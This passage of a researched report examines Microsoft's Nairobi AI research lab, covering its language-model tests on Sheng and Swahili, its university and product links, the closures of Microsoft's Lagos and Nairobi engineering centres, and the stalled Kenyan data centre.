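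The published numbers suggest a simpler explanation for Gemma 3's score, which is that it often failed to give a valid label. The researchers multiplied each model's F1 score by the share of messages it validly labelled, which was only 48% for Gemma 3. Dividing its score of 0.47 by 0.48 gives about 0.98, so it did as well as GPT-4 on the messages it labelled. The same is true of Mistral-7B. Failing to label a message is a different problem from misunderstanding Sheng, although both models may have skipped the harder messages, and a tool that leaves half the chat unlabelled is no use to a facilitator.

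GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it had written the new messages and picked the best versions. Human reviewers found 68% of a sample natural, while GPT-4, as a judge, approved 97%. The reviewers noticed that GPT-4 often made negative messages too harsh and changed local shorthand into standard Swahili.

Newer models have replaced nearly all those in these two tests, so the scores are out of date. The lab's most recent large comparison, PazaBench, covers speech, so it can't show whether today's chatbots would recognise the put-down about school.

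### Translation, other projects and products

Researchers can quickly score the output of translation software with COMET, a widely used program trained on human ratings. Its scores can be misleading for languages in which its training included few or no ratings. In April 2024, Microsoft Research featured a project to extend COMET to African languages that have little data.

The lab's main published results on health come from the chat tests, and its main results on farming come from the Paza trials. Microsoft Research also lists work on fine-tuning models to improve flood forecasts, but lists no results for it.

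Microsoft has written more about how it hopes the lab's research will change its products than about changes already made. Influencing how Microsoft builds and tests products is a stated goal of the lab's small-business research, and the design ideas from the generative AI study are still proposals. According to her profile, O'Neill's work has shaped products, but the only example given is an award-winning remote troubleshooting system, which probably dates from her photocopier research at Xerox. Paza is a clearer example of the lab turning fieldwork into technology, because farmers helped correct its models before their release.

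## What is the lab's place in Microsoft's Africa strategy?

The lab was a small addition to a plan mainly to hire African software engineers to work on Microsoft's global products. Microsoft wanted the lab to contribute research, links with universities and a better understanding of African users. The company closed the Lagos half of the Africa Development Centre in 2024, and in October 2026 employees in Nairobi said that theirs was closing too. By mid-October Microsoft hadn't said what this meant for the lab.

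### Engineers for the whole company

When Microsoft announced the ADC in May 2019, it expected to invest $100 million over the first five years. According to Microsoft's *Furthering our investment in Africa*, it planned to have 100 full-time engineers by the end of 2019 and 500 across Nairobi and Lagos by 2023. It hoped the centres would help it listen to African customers, and named finance, farming and off-grid energy as areas of interest. It also wanted African engineers to be able to build products for the world without leaving home.

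Hiring went faster than planned. By March 2022 the Nairobi centre had over 450 full-time employees, according to Microsoft (2022), though some worked in fields such as market research. That December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had more than 500 engineers in Nairobi and more than 200 in Lagos, as Dastin (2022) reported for Reuters. The two centres had passed their joint target by at least 200 people.

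The lab's neighbours, Microsoft's engineering teams in Nairobi, worked on Microsoft 365, identity systems, Windows, security and developer tools, according to Wakoba (2026) in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk*. They could change software used all over the world, but designing for Africa wasn't their main job.

### What the lab was meant to add

One of the lab's main goals is to influence the design of Microsoft products so that they serve African users and businesses better, according to Microsoft's *Africa Development Center*. In 2020 Microsoft promised to combine the lab's research with product development and to involve local universities.

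O'Neill told Microsoft Research about two working relationships inside the company, one of them with the Copilot Language Globalization team. Her researchers and Microsoft Research India were working out how to test models in languages from French and German, through Swahili and Hindi, to those with very little data. She said that in four or five months the work had produced scientific papers and affected the product. She didn't give an example of a change to Copilot or say where the Copilot team was based.

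The other relationship was with the Microsoft Garage, a workshop in the Nairobi building where employees, students and community groups could try out ideas. Maxamed Axmed from the lab trained the Garage's staff to use language and vision models, and the staff introduced the models to small businesses. Lawyers used them to write contracts, and car dealers used them for sales documents. O'Neill planned to send researchers to see what these businesses were doing and what else they needed. The lab's study of generative AI in small businesses, which included a Kenyan law firm, may have grown out of this. If so, the Garage gave the lab the kind of introduction that O'Neill had relied on in Bangalore.

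The ADC's web page says the lab's first project, a report on small and medium-sized businesses, "helped transform businesses" during the pandemic. The report recorded how 40 businesses had already changed, and Microsoft offers no evidence that it changed them or anyone else. The page also mentions work on climate change with the Green Belt Movement, a Kenyan environmental organisation, but gives no results.

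### Links with universities

At the 2022 opening, Microsoft promised a visiting researcher programme, summer schools and a place for student projects, according to TechArena's sponsored article *Microsoft Africa Research Institute Opens at the ADC offices in Nairobi* (2022). It also said the lab's first three doctoral fellows would work there as interns that year.

Microsoft kept the promise about fellowships, at least at first. According to Microsoft Research's *MSR Africa PhD Fellowship*, applicants could propose research on the future of work, health or machine intelligence. But Microsoft Research paused its call for proposals in 2023 while it changed the fellowship programme. The evidence for visiting researchers and summer schools is weaker. Microsoft Research lists both as part of the lab's approach to universities, which shows that it still intended to offer them but doesn't show how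 often it has done so.

The clearest local partnership is with Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), near Nairobi. O'Neill visited in September 2025, when the university and Microsoft recommitted to working together on training and research. According to JKUAT, she said Microsoft was keen to support postgraduates, especially doctoral students. The university's vice-chancellor said the partnership had helped it revise two computing degrees, which now cover applied machine learning, virtual reality, quantum computing and user experience design. The engineering centre contributed more to this than the lab did, in keeping with the ADC's original promise to develop a curriculum with local universities.

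The lab's research partnerships extend well beyond Kenya. Microsoft's *PhD Research Intern* (2025), a December job advertisement, describes African Health Stories, a project with Stellenbosch University and the University of Pretoria in South Africa and Swansea University in Wales. The partners are building a tool that generates stories in pictures, speech and text to help patients apply health advice to their own circumstances. The intern's job was to help adapt the stories to different cultures. Microsoft Research's *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* lists people from the University of Oxford and the Mastercard Foundation among those working on the project behind the 2024 white paper.

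Much of this collaboration doesn't depend on engineers being nearby, though the JKUAT curriculum work might, because the university revised its courses with the ADC.

### The retreat from Lagos

Microsoft made its first known cuts in Nairobi in March 2023, when it dismissed several employees, mainly at the ADC. Abuya couldn't establish how many (*Microsoft Fires Unknown Number of Devs, Managers in Nairobi*, 2023).

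On 8 May 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it would close the Lagos centre, about two years after opening its offices there. A spokesperson called such adjustments "a necessary and regular part of managing our business", as Dzirutwe (2024) reported for Reuters. The company didn't say how many people would lose their jobs, but it told Techeconomy that there were "no impacts" on the centre in Kenya.

Nairobi even seemed likely to benefit from Microsoft's cuts in Nigeria. According to TechCabal's *Microsoft shrinks Nigerian office from six to two floors*, layoffs in May and July removed most of the Nigerian engineering team, and a person familiar with the matter said Microsoft had asked the remaining engineers to move to Kenya. The sales team stayed in Lagos and was largely unaffected. Microsoft said throughout that it was committed to Nigeria and would continue to operate there.

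The lab joined Microsoft Research about a week after the announcement about Lagos. The timing is the only evidence that the move was a rescue. Microsoft said it made the move because of the nature of the lab's research, and it was still telling people that the Nairobi centre was safe.

### What happened in Nairobi in October 2026?

On Monday 12 October 2026 Microsoft gave staff at the Nairobi centre news about their jobs. Employees told the trade publication CIO Africa that the whole centre was closing. Techweez's *Microsoft Shuts Down Africa Development Centre in Nairobi* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft's statement did not use the word "closure" or deny that the centre was closing.

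Microsoft said "proposed changes" in a global restructuring had "impacted the engineering department in Kenya". It said it would keep employees in the country and continue to support customers in the region. According to *Microsoft’s Africa Development Centre in Nairobi is inexplicably closing down* (Thome, 2026), the company had also been laying off staff elsewhere, including in its other African operations.

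Press reports disagreed about how much would close. Wakoba reported that about 400 jobs were at risk and that fewer than ten people might remain at the centre. Capital FM, a Nairobi broadcaster whose story allAfrica republished, said that only part of the centre would close. The Microsoft statement it quoted gave no proportion. On 16 October, *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026) still described the closure as reported rather than confirmed.

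These accounts may differ less than they appear to. If Microsoft closes every engineering team but keeps a few other staff in the building, it would be reasonable for engineers to say the centre is closing and for the company to say part of it will stay.

On the same day, William Kabogo, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information and the digital economy, met a Microsoft delegation led by Jeff Bullwinkel, one of the company's senior lawyers for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Kabogo said he had stressed the importance of retaining local talent, protecting jobs at the engineering centre and keeping investors confident in Kenya's technology sector. He said Microsoft had reaffirmed its long-term commitment to the country. He gave no job numbers, and Techweez noted that it was unclear whether the closure had prompted the meeting.

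According to Wakoba, Microsoft hadn't said as of 13 October whether the changes would affect the lab or the Garage. Thome's 16 October account doesn't mention the lab's future. O'Neill's Microsoft Research profile named her as the lab's director in September, before the news, so it doesn't show whether she still has the post.

If Wakoba's 400 employees include the researchers, hardly any researchers can be staying, because fewer than ten of the 400 are. But Microsoft may count the researchers separately, as part of Microsoft Research, in which case those numbers don't cover them.

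### Could the lab do without the engineers?

Without engineers in the same building, the researchers would have a harder time showing a product team what they had found in the field, or learning early enough what the team was planning. The lab might also lose the Garage and its contacts with small businesses.

If the centre closed, the lab could still build things with its own engineers and designers. It already works remotely with Microsoft Research India, and its work with the Copilot team may never have depended on the Nairobi building. The lab has published few examples of Nairobi product teams changing something because of its research, so it would lose an opportunity to influence products more than a proven way of doing so.

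The lab could even benefit in the short term, since several hundred experienced engineers would be looking for work in Nairobi and it might be able to hire some of them. In the longer term, though, fewer young engineers would have a reason to learn how Microsoft develops its products, and researchers who wanted to move into product work might have to leave Kenya.

Being part of Microsoft Research gives the lab some protection. The October statement was about engineering operations, and a research division may judge a lab by its papers and its usefulness to the whole company rather than by cost, as an engineering site might be judged. O'Neill has also worked to make the lab relevant outside Africa, which should help if it is judged on its usefulness to the company.

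The protection may not be strong. In March 2025, ten months after the move, Microsoft (2025) still described the lab as "also part of the ADC". This could mean the two shared a building, or they also shared managers or a budget. The restructuring was also global, so Microsoft Research may have to make its own savings. And the promise to keep employees in Kenya doesn't specifically cover researchers. Microsoft made a similar promise in Nigeria, where most of the engineers left and the sales team stayed.

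If Microsoft closed the lab, it could keep some of its staff, as Xerox kept O'Neill after closing its Cambridge lab. But a researcher who moved abroad could no longer do the everyday fieldwork in Kenya that was the reason for having a lab there.

### Data centres, training and grants

Microsoft's largest plan for Kenya was a data centre. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion investment package that included a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, north-west of Nairobi. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya*, the companies hoped to open it within two years with a capacity of 100 megawatts, and might eventually expand it to 1,000. That would exceed the combined capacity of the state energy company's four geothermal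 plants in the area, which was just over 700 megawatts.

In November 2025 Ruto admitted that Kenya might not generate enough electricity for such a project, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. By May 2026 the data centre was unlikely to go ahead, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported. A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave another reason. The talks had broken down, according to people familiar with them, because the government couldn't guarantee to pay for as much capacity each year as Microsoft wanted.

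Both explanations may be true. A lack of power is an obvious obstacle to the full 1,000 megawatts, while the argument over payments could have stopped even the first phase. Tanui, a Kenyan official, insisted that the plans had "not failed or withdrawn", according to PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country*. In September, Whitehead (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* that Nganga was inheriting Microsoft's "most stalled African project", apparently the data centre. Nganga has a background in government relations and was at the October meeting with Kabogo.

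The training programmes have continued. In 2024, Microsoft announced that it would train a million Kenyans in AI and cybersecurity. In June 2026, *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Microsoft's partnership with the government would cover all 47 counties. The ADC has run a much smaller cybersecurity course that aimed to train 100 young people. By March 2025, 29 of them had found jobs. A course can reach far more people than a research lab, but it teaches them to use technology that Microsoft has already designed.

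The 2024 package with G42 also included AI models in local languages, according to Communications Africa's *Microsoft, G42 invest in Kenya's digital future*. This overlaps with the lab's research, but Microsoft also supports such work in other ways. Bwire (2026) reported in *Africa's AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People* that Microsoft joined the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and Masakhane in August 2026 in backing 26 African-language AI projects. Another Microsoft group, the AI for Good Lab, has worked with the charity Amref Health Africa to predict malnutrition among young children in Kenya.

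Grants like these might produce better data and models than a small lab could alone, and they leave more of the work with African organisations. They are less likely to give someone in Nairobi a say in how Copilot works. Kabogo said that Microsoft and the government would draw up a joint plan for AI in government, digital public services, cybersecurity, infrastructure and skills, but he didn't list research.
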